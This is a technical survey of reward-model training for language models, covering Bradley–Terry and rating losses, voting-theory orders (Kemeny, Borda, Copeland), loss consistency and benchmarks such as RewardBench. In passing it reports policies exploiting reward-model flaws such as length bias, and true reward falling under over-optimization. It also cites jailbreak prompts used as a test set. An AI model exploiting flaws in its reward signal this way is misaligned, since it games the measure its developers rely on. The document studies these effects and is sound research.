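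| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 89.1 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 52.9 |
| Ratings only | 70.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Both, comparison head | 88.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| Both, rating head | 90.2 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 40.8 | 56.3 |

Training on pairs beat training on ratings by 2.9 points on average, but each method won two of the four categories. The averages are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and most scores outside ordinary chat are below it. These models had learned something that tended to make them prefer the worse response on the harder pairs, so they are a poor basis for choosing between losses. The gain from joint training is more interesting because the comparisons were derived from the ratings and added no new judgements. It suggests that models learn different things from the same data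 under the two losses, though a test with stronger models would be more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on these reward models and scored the policies with a separate, larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. When the reward model used for training had seen only comparisons from the same source as the test prompts, the policies' scores rose at first and then fell. Policies trained on the joint model kept improving. A policy has less room to exploit a flaw such as a bias towards long answers if the shared features must also predict verbosity. However, the larger model was itself trained on human comparisons, so it may share some flaws with the reward models used to train the policies.

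### Classifying single responses

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward is used only to pick the best of several responses, it can be any increasing function of the true reward, a property they call *order consistency*. Both Bradley–Terry training and simpler methods have this property.

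Their alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on single responses, with winners labelled 1 and losers 0. Training doesn't use the information about which responses were paired. Any standard classification method works, including decision trees, which are awkward to train on differences between scores.

Such labels have a known flaw, which is that they depend on the opponent, but this doesn't affect the ranking if all responses to a prompt face opponents from the same pool. The classifier then learns each response's average chance of winning, and under the Bradley–Terry model a stronger response has a higher average. For example, if three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0 and each pair is compared equally often, they win 81%, 50% and 19% of their comparisons. The log-odds of those shares are 1.42, 0 and −1.42, so the gaps are wider than the true ones, but the order is correct.

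The argument fails when responses are matched unevenly. Suppose a response with a score of 1 meets only one with a score of 2, and a response with a score of 0 meets only one with a score of −1. The first wins 27% of the time and the second 73%, so the classifier ranks the second higher. Training on score gaps avoids this mistake if other comparisons connect the two pairs, or if what the model learns about features in one pair applies to the other. The classifier avoids it if responses are paired at random, but may not if people are shown the pairs that a current model is least able to separate.

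Whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, the number of misordered comparisons can't exceed the number of misclassified responses, because a comparison is in the right order whenever the classifier puts the winner above its threshold and the loser below it. The bound is loose when judges are noisy. In the example with three responses, even the best possible classifier misclassifies an average of 0.59 responses per comparison, because the middle response wins half the time. But the true order contradicts only 22% of comparisons.

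Sun, Shen and Ton compared the methods in more than 12,000 set-ups, with six language models and two data sets. They varied the number of comparisons, the rate of wrong labels and the way responses were paired. The classifiers were competitive with Bradley–Terry training. The researchers used existing reward models instead of people to label the comparisons, which made so many tests practical and let them control the errors. However, simulated judges don't have all the biases and disagreements of real ones.

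Training a policy with a KL penalty requires more than order consistency, because the result also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A classifier's scores may therefore be good enough for choosing the best of ten responses but need rescaling before they can serve as rewards. If the gaps are stretched unevenly, multiplying all the scores by the same number does not correct them.

*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a policy without preference pairs by giving each response its own loss. The method is named after the psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired its formula. It suits data such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down, which arrive for one response at a time.

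### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) mixes the two approaches differently. Its model gives a response a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that the language model already assigns to those digits as its next word. It still learns from comparisons. The probability that the preferred response wins is the probability that its rating is higher when both ratings are drawn independently:

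P = Σ P(preferred gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s),

where the sum runs over the ratings s, and the loss is −log P. Suppose the preferred response is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the rejected one a 6 or a 7. Then P is 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is the chance of a tie, which the loss counts against the model. To rank responses, the program uses the average rating, here 7.5 and 6.5.

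Unlike a single score, a distribution over ratings can show uncertainty by being spread out. Training on comparisons alone doesn't make the ratings grades, however. The loss is zero if the preferred response certainly gets a 5 and the other a 4, but also if they certainly get a 9 and an 8, or a 2 and a 1. The limits of the scale restrict the constant that can be added to every rating, but don't fix its value.

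To fix the level, the method adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to some responses and trains the model to put most of the probability on 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. These labels bring back pointwise information, but developers can buy just a few and use ordinary comparisons for the rest of the data.

In the paper's comparison on shared data, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 31,000 role-play examples, with and without an equal amount of general data, and tested it on 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The figures are pair accuracies in per cent.

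| Training | Role play only | With general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with an added margin | 71.0 | 75.3 |
| Ordinal ratings | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Ordinal ratings with quality labels | 72.1 | 75.8 |

Changing only the model's form from Bradley–Terry to ordinal ratings gained 0.9 and 0.6 points. With general data, Bradley–Terry training with a margin did better than ordinal ratings without labels. Differences this small could be due to chance, since many test pairs share a question. The advantage was more consistent with a 32-billion-parameter model, where going back to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1% on every benchmark.

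For the 32-billion-parameter model, the quality labels raised ranking accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of questions with verifiable answers, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect the drop came from their labels for general data, which an AI system produced with only simple manual corrections.

The labels had a clearer effect on the absolute scores. Experts picked 100 good and 100 bad responses, and the model trained with labels scored most of the good ones between 7 and 9 and most of the bad ones between 1 and 3. Developers can use such scores to reject any response below a fixed grade without comparing it to another.

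## When judgements conflict: the order each loss recovers, 2010–2026

When people disagree, different losses can put the same items in different orders. This can happen even with unlimited data and a function flexible enough to give every item any score.

Suppose five judges each compare every pair of three responses, A, B and C. Three judges rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Result |
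|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 |
| A against C | 3–2 |
| B against C | 5–0 |

The order A, B, C matches the majority preference on every pair and contradicts 4 of the 15 comparisons, the fewest possible. But fitting every score gap to 1 by least squares gives A, B and C scores of 0.133, 0.267 and −0.4. The resulting order, B, A, C, contradicts 5 comparisons. The logistic loss gives scores of 0.31, 0.62 and −0.93, which produce the same order, although most judges prefer A to B.

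The comparisons with C cause this. If the judges compared only A and B, every common loss would put A first. But each response has a single score for all its comparisons, so the results against C also affect the gap between A and B. B's unanimous win over C raises B's score a lot, while A's narrow win raises A's score only a little.

The majorities in this example don't form a cycle, but they break a rule that follows from score gaps, which Fang and colleagues call *strong stochastic transitivity*. If i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i must beat k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Here A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 100% of the time, so A should always beat C, but it does so only 60% of the time.

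### Kemeny and Borda orders

The order that contradicts the fewest comparisons is the *Kemeny order*. When people compare every pair equally often, sorting by number of wins gives the *Borda order*. Both names come from voting theory. In the example, B has 7 wins, A has 6 and C has 2, so the Borda order is B, A, C.

To see why the logistic loss leads to the Borda order, rewrite the loss for one comparison, which i won against j:

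log(1 + exp(−(f(i) − f(j)))) = log(exp(f(i)) + exp(f(j))) − f(i).

The first term on the right is the same whoever wins. The total loss is the sum of these terms over all comparisons minus the sum of wins(i) × f(i), so only the second sum depends on the results. Suppose an item with more wins had a lower score than an item with fewer. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, swapping the two scores leaves the first sum unchanged and increases the second, which lowers the loss, so the original scores didn't minimize it.

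Least squares also sorts by wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons. The argument doesn't work for the hinge or exponential loss. On the five judges' comparisons, the exponential loss also gives the order B, A, C, but the hinge loss gives A and B the same score and C a score one point lower.

The Kemeny and Borda orders agree if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is enough data. An item with a higher score then wins a majority of comparisons against every lower-scoring item and has a higher average chance of winning. The two orders can differ when no set of scores fits the preferences.

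### Unequal numbers of comparisons

Suppose each of the five judges compares A with B three times, giving the same answer each time, and compares the other pairs once. The result for A against B is now 9–6. Least squares puts A ahead of B by 0.057, and the logistic loss also puts A first. The judges' opinions are the same as before, but the extra comparisons give the gap between A and B more weight. The Kemeny order is A, B, C with or without the repeats. When the majorities have no cycles or ties, the order that agrees with all of them always contradicts the fewest judgements, however often people compare each pair.

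When pairs are compared unequal numbers of times, counting wins is no longer equivalent to fitting scores. Fang and colleagues point out that counting methods are fast and robust but ignore indirect evidence from chains of comparisons. Least squares and Bradley–Terry use this evidence, but it can outweigh direct comparisons between two items.

### Consistency

A surrogate loss is *consistent* with the disagreement error if, given unlimited data, minimising the surrogate also minimises the disagreement error. The five judges show that the logistic and squared losses aren't consistent for every set of preferences. A computer can minimise most convex losses quickly, so if one of these were consistent for every set of preferences, minimising it would be a fast way to find the Kemeny order. That search is NP-hard, so convex losses generally can't be consistent unless P = NP.

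Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, asked whether the problem disappears when preferences are orderly. They define the net preference for i over j as the weight of the preferences for i over j minus the weight of those for j over i. They call a set of preferences *low-noise* if, whenever the net preferences for i over j and for j over k are both positive, the net preference for i over k is at least their sum. This rules out cycles and makes the best order easy to find.

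Even so, they proved that no loss of the usual pairwise form is consistent under this condition. The result covers sums of a convex function of each score gap, with weights that depend on the strength of each preference. It also covers losses that require a larger gap for a stronger preference. Their proof uses three items, and the following numbers meet its conditions:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
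| 1 against 2 | 5–0 |
| 2 against 3 | 1–0 |
| 1 against 3 | 16–10 |

The numbers stand for proportions in an unlimited amount of data, so people always prefer item 2 to item 3 but rarely compare them. The net preference for 1 over 3 is 6, which equals 5 + 1, so the preferences are low-noise. The best order is 1, 2, 3. Least squares instead puts item 3 above item 2 by 0.43, and the logistic loss also reverses them. Item 3 won 10 of its 26 comparisons with item 1, while item 2 lost all 5 of its comparisons with item 1, so the indirect evidence favours item 3. That is a reasonable inference if the items lie on a scale, but it is a mistake under the disagreement error, because everyone who compares items 2 and 3 prefers item 2.

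The remedy in the 2010 paper is a linear loss with a penalty on large scores. With a squared penalty, it is

Σ a(i, j)(f(j) − f(i)) + ν Σ f(i)²,

where a(i, j) is the weight of the preferences for i over j, and ν > 0. If every item can have its own score, the best score for item i is its weighted wins minus its weighted losses, divided by 2ν. In the example, wins minus losses are 11, −4 and −7, which gives the right order. Duchi and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent whenever the preferences are low-noise. The five judges' preferences are not, since the net preference for A over C is 1 and the other two add up to 6, and there the linear loss also puts B first.

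They tested the linear loss on 100,000 MovieLens ratings from 943 users, weighting each pair of films by the difference between their ratings. The low-noise condition holds when the weights are differences between scores. With 160,000 training pairs, the average weighted pair loss on new data was 0.461 for the linear loss and 0.474 for both the hinge and logistic losses. The linear loss had the lowest average with every amount of training data tested, but the margin was small. The theory may not explain this result, since it assumes that a function can give each film any score, while the functions tested were weighted sums of features.

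Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, strengthened the negative results and proposed a different remedy, combining people's preferences before training. For one search query, for example, a program can average many users' comparisons, turn the averages into a relevance score for each page, and then fit those scores. Consistent convex losses exist for data of this kind. The difficult choice is then how to combine the comparisons, since averaging wins and following majorities can give different scores.

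### Two classes of items

Preferences can't conflict in this way when they come from two classes, such as relevant and irrelevant documents. Let η(x) be the probability that a user finds document x relevant. If η is 0.5 for one document and 0.4 for another, the first is relevant and the second irrelevant with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while the reverse has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The document with the higher η is always more likely to be preferred, so sorting by η gives the highest AUC.

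Gao and Zhou (2012) proved in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that a pairwise loss is consistent in this setting if it is convex and differentiable, never increases as the gap grows, and has a negative slope at zero.

| Loss for a gap z | Consistent with AUC? |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes |
| Logistic | Yes |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − z)² | Yes |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − z) | No |
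| Absolute difference between z and 1 | No |

The logistic loss works because the best score gap for each pair is the difference between the two documents' log-odds of relevance, so scoring each document by its log-odds gives every pair its best gap. The same argument applies to the exponential loss, where the best gap is half as large.

For the hinge loss, the best gap is 1 for every pair with different values of η. Three documents can't all be one point apart, so no set of scores gives every pair its best gap. With η values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, minimizing the loss gives the first two documents the same score. Rounding off the corner of the hinge makes the loss consistent, however small the rounded part. The ordinary hinge loss is also consistent when no document is relevant to some users and irrelevant to others.

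Least squares doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, because its loss rises again once the gap exceeds 1. A direct calculation shows that it still gives the right order. Let p be the overall share of relevant documents. Setting the derivative for each document to zero gives a score equal to a constant plus a positive multiple of

(η/p) / (η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p)),

which rises with η.

Gao and Zhou also bound how much imperfect training can raise the disagreement error. If the average exponential loss is ε above its minimum, the disagreement error is at most √ε above its own minimum. For the logistic loss, the bound is 2√ε, so an excess loss of 0.01 could add up to 0.2 to the disagreement error.

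### Judges who want different things

Preference data for language models comes from many people, and developers usually train one reward model on all of it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the model's input leaves out something that affects the choices. They use the term *hidden context* for the missing information, such as the judge's identity, instructions or passing mood.

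When judgements conflict, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each response any score. A small penalty on large scores doesn't affect the order.

Regression on ratings would instead recover each response's average value to the judges. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. Reading about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students, slightly annoys the majority, while a minority depends on the grant. Comparisons record which response each person prefers but not how strongly, so training leads the chatbot to mention the grant less.

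With the five judges, Bradley–Terry training can put the wrong item first even when the majorities and the average values give the same order. Suppose the three who prefer A value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, in the same order as the majorities, but Bradley–Terry training still puts B first. No other method can reliably recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, because different values can produce the same comparisons. If the three judges' values were 2, 1 and 0, and the other two judges' were 0, 20 and 10, every comparison would come out the same, but the averages would be 1.2, 8.6 and 4, making B the best and A the worst.

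Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the order does match the average values if the differences between a judge's values and the averages are random, independent from one response to another, and follow the same distribution for every response. The distribution must also meet a mild condition, which normal and uniform noise satisfy. Slips of attention may come close to meeting these requirements, but a lasting difference in taste probably doesn't.

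A synthetic test shows how the order can change when judges agree about some options and split over others. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to every judge, while an option a at or above 0.8 is worth 2a to half the judges and nothing to the rest. Option 0.9 is worth more on average than option 0.7. But half the judges prefer option 0.9 to nearly every other option and the rest prefer it to almost none, so its Borda count is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for option 0.7. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda count.

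Borda counts also reward tactical voting. If the three judges who favour A falsely report the ranking A, C, B, then A has 6 wins, C has 5 and B has 4, so A now comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. They trained it on HH-RLHF, a data set in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested it on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer.

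| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores a response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, so a response that is very good by one standard and very bad by the other gets a low score. It failed about half as often as the standard model but was two points less accurate. Without the cautious rule, the same model did worse than the standard one, so the gain came from the rule. The test measured which answers the reward models scored higher, not how a policy trained with those models would behave.

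### Linear rewards and voting rules

Under the conditions of the Borda result, a reward model scores response A above response B if everyone prefers A to B, a property voting theorists call *Pareto optimality*. A wins at least as often as B against any third response, and it also wins their direct comparison, so it has the higher Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that Pareto optimality can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

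*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the theorem for convex losses that never increase as the score gap grows, and for strictly convex losses such as the squared loss, as long as some gap has a lower loss than a gap of zero. The hinge, exponential, logistic and squared losses all qualify. With any of these losses, the learned order can contradict a unanimous preference, and it can differ from the majority order even when some weighted sum would produce that order.

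An example with three prompts, each with two responses, shows how this happens. For each prompt, the table gives the features of the first response minus those of the second. Three judges score responses with weights (2, 1) on the two features, and two judges use weights (−1, −2).

| Prompt | Feature difference | Judges preferring the first response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3 of 5 |
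| 3 | (0.01, −0.01) | 5 of 5 |

Weights of (2, 1) agree with the majority on all three prompts, but minimizing the logistic loss gives weights of about (0.04, 0.38). The first prompt has a large feature difference, so a small weight is enough to match a 3–2 vote, while the second prompt needs a larger weight to match the same vote. The second feature therefore gets more weight than the first, and the reward model gives the higher score to the second response to prompt 3, which nobody chose.

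The third prompt has almost no influence on the weights because its two responses have nearly the same features. The proof in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* also relies on a pair of nearly identical candidates. For such pairs the difference in reward is tiny, so the violation matters mainly when people care a lot about something that the features barely capture. A large language model that learns its own features is better able to avoid the problem than a model with a fixed list of features.

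According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a linear rule based on Copeland's voting method satisfies both requirements. Copeland's method counts how many opponents each candidate beats by a majority, whatever the margin. In the five-judge example, A beats two opponents, B one and C none, so A comes first.

### What training recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the preference probabilities in the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. They show that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence. The average gives more weight to pairs that people compare more often. For the five judges, the closest probabilities are:

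| Preference | Share of judges | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Every fitted probability is off by about 0.18, and more data from the same judges wouldn't reduce the error. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error was 0.028 when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model and 0.066 when they didn't.

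Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a perfect fit. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources, the Bradley–Terry model holds and the score of a response y is

log(probability that the first source writes y / probability that the second source writes y).

A developer can arrange this by pairing responses from a good model with responses from a bad one. If the good model is three times as likely as the bad one to write a certain response, that response's score is log 3, or about 1.1. But this score measures how typical a response is of the good model, so a harmless habit of that model also earns reward. The scores can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly without measuring quality. Independence also fails when a person makes the better response by editing the worse one.

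With limited data, accuracy depends on two further conditions. The true score gaps must be large enough that moderate errors don't reverse them, and the compared pairs must constrain the scores the model will need later, a property called *connectivity*. To measure it, Pukdee and colleagues take two candidate scoring functions and compute how much their gaps differ on the compared pairs, relative to how much the functions differ on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. If it is near zero, two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test responses.

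When every item has its own score, this number is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. For three items, it is 0.5 if half the comparisons are between items 1 and 2 and half between items 2 and 3, and 1 if the comparisons are spread evenly over all three pairs. The eigenvalue is 0 if the graph is disconnected.

They tested both conditions by training a linear reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They evaluated all four models on the same test questions from UltraFeedback.

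| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but beats the two safety data sets, which fits its higher connectivity. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only four data sets, UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of question, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. A reward model also supplied the test labels, so the results are little evidence about conflicts between people.

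### Majorities or strength of support

The argument for the disagreement error is that minimizing it gives the Kemeny order, which puts a response first if it beats every other by a majority. The Borda order may not, and it also depends on which other responses people see. Adding a response D to the five-judge example can move A ahead of B. If the three judges rank A, D, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A, D, then A has 11 wins and B has 9, although no judge has changed their mind about A and B. A developer can therefore change which of two responses gets the higher reward by sampling different alternatives.

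One argument for Borda-like losses is that they use the size of each majority. Two judges put A last, while nobody puts B below second, and the 5–0 result for B over C is stronger evidence than either 3–2 result. These losses are also practical, because a reward model needs one function that works for millions of prompts, while a program that finds the Kemeny order by trying every order could do so for a handful of responses.

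Each order is also the best estimate under a particular theory of mistakes. Suppose there is a true order and every comparison contradicts it with the same probability q, below ½. An order that contradicts k of the 15 comparisons then gives the data a probability of

qᵏ(1 − q)¹⁵⁻ᵏ,

which is highest when k is smallest, so the Kemeny order is the most likely. The Bradley–Terry model assumes instead that mistakes are more common between items of similar quality, and with equal numbers of comparisons it leads to the Borda order. For slips of judgement, the second theory is more plausible, since people rarely confuse an excellent summary with gibberish. Neither theory applies if the two groups of judges simply want different things. Choosing between A and B is then a question of whose wishes should count and how much, which no theory of mistakes can answer.

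### A preference function of two responses

A model can avoid the compromise between pairs by taking two responses as input and predicting which one people prefer, as the PREF function of Cohen and colleagues did in the 1990s. For the five judges, such a model can learn all three probabilities exactly.

The older method then had to turn these predictions into an order. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed, trains a policy on them directly. The goal is a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In game theory, this is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither of two competing players can do better by changing strategy. IPO also rewards a response for being preferred to others, but those others come from a fixed source. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) lists Nash learning alongside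 reward-model training as a method with a natural counterpart in voting theory.

In the five-judge example, the solution without the KL penalty is to always write A, which beats each alternative 60% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to play each move a third of the time. A reward model trained on the same data would give the three moves equal scores, so a policy that always played rock would get as much reward as one that mixed its moves, even though paper always beats rock.

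The method takes more computation than scoring, partly because there are more pairs than responses. The value of a response also depends on the opposing policy, which changes during training, so the program has to keep generating new opponents. There is no score to use as a cut-off, and picking the best of several responses brings back the problem of cycles. Because the method follows majorities, the policy here always writes the response that two of the five judges like least.

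Fang and colleagues describe two intermediate approaches. One estimates the whole table of preference probabilities but assumes it has a simple structure, so the pairs people compared help fill in the rest. The other uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, with separate scores for each group of judges. Two groups would be enough to reproduce the five judges' choices as closely as desired. But such mixtures are hard to analyse, and knowing what each group prefers doesn't determine whether a single policy should write A or B.

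## Since 2022: pair accuracy as the test of a reward model

Developers usually grade a reward model by its pair accuracy on new comparisons, which is one minus the disagreement error, whichever loss they used to train it. This test takes little compute because it requires no policy training, and the free constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect it. But pair accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy trained on them also responds to their size.

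### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model gets the item right if it gives the chosen response the higher score, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Some items pair correct code with buggy code, and others test whether the model distinguishes requests that deserve a refusal from those that don't.

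The best scores were already about 94%, so *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right and three wrong responses, and the right one must get the highest score, so guessing gives 25%. The same pair accuracy can produce different results on this test. If the right response loses 10% of its pairs, the result can be anywhere from 70%, if each failed prompt has one misordered pair, to 90%, if each has three.

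About 70% of the prompts are real questions that people asked chatbots and that earlier tests had not used. The table's last column gives the results of the model with the highest average in the 2025 paper, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, if two language models agree on them | 84.6 |
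| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | A wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Going along with a request it should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer to a question with several right ones | 81.2 |

The final score, here 84.1, is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

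Ties is the only domain where the size of the gaps between scores matters. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If red scores 5, green 3 and brown 2, the order is correct, but the model loses part of the credit because the gap between red and green is 2 and the gap between green and brown is only 1.

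*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses the benchmark to test language models as judges. The judges pick the best of four responses, so the researchers leave out Ties. The judges' averages are therefore not comparable with the 84.1 above.

### Choosing a response and training a policy

The size of the gaps between scores matters in training with a KL penalty, but not in *best-of-n sampling*, where the policy writes n responses and the program returns the one with the highest score.

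Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often, and the penalty weight β is 1. If the good response scores higher, the probability of getting it is:

| Score gap | After training with the penalty | Best of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.75 |

The middle column is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), which comes from the formula for the ideal policy. Best-of-two returns the bad response only if the policy writes it both times, which happens a quarter of the time.

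All three reward models have perfect pair accuracy on this prompt, but training with the smallest gap barely changes the policy. The size of the gap also determines how much a mistake harms the trained policy. If the bad response scores higher, best-of-two returns the good one with probability 0.25 for any gap. After training, the good response has a probability of 0.475 if the gap is 0.1 and only 0.018 if it is 4, although both cases count as one mistake in pair accuracy.

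A smaller β can compensate when every gap is too small, but no single β suits two prompts where the choice matters equally if the gap is 0.1 on one and 4 on the other.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

These probabilities describe the end of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how long training takes to reach that point. Their central quantity is *reward variance*, the variance in the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses. For the two equally likely responses above, score gaps of 0.1, 1 and 4 give reward variances of 0.0025, 0.25 and 4.

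If the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of the good response, the gradient of the average reward is p(1 − p) × gap, where p is the good response's probability. At the start, p is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.025 for a gap of 0.1 and 1 for a gap of 4. A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues showed that it can't when the variance is low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

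V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own scores.

The variance of a reward model's scores depends on which responses the policy writes, as well as on the scale of the scores. Suppose a reward model ranks three responses correctly, with scores of 1, 0.99 and −1. These scores are well spread out on a benchmark that includes all three responses. But if the policy almost never writes the third, the variance is close to zero, and multiplying the scores by a modest constant doesn't help much. A policy that often writes the third response would learn faster from the same scores, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

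Razin and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting where every response has its own parameter, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to train on, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast. The inaccurate model in their proof gives one good response a much higher score than all others and misorders nearly all other pairs. The proof shows that such cases are possible but doesn't establish that they are typical.

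Their main experiment used a large reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained five smaller reward models on its choices, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of these models and ArmoRM, all on the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
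|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each reward model. Training on the compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For about the first two passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

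After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation means little, because there were only six reward models and one was deliberately made perfectly accurate and slow.

The advantage of high variance may also be temporary. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could fall. High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

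### How well accuracy predicts the result

The case for pair accuracy is strong for best-of-n sampling. A reward model that orders every pair correctly always picks the best of the n responses. Malik and colleagues tested 113 imperfect reward models by having each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. But the models ranged from poor to very good, and a high correlation over such a wide range doesn't guarantee that the scores rank the best few correctly.

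The link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy is weaker for reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same kind of data with different shares of the labels flipped. It treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, it divided the gain in true reward from optimizing the copy by the gain from optimizing the true reward. The rank correlation between this ratio and the copy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

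The choice of test pairs matters too. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test pairs set very good responses against average ones. For best-of-n, accuracy on pairs of average and poor responses was the better predictor. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so the reward model has to separate responses that are already good. Using five responses per prompt instead of two also improved the predictions slightly.

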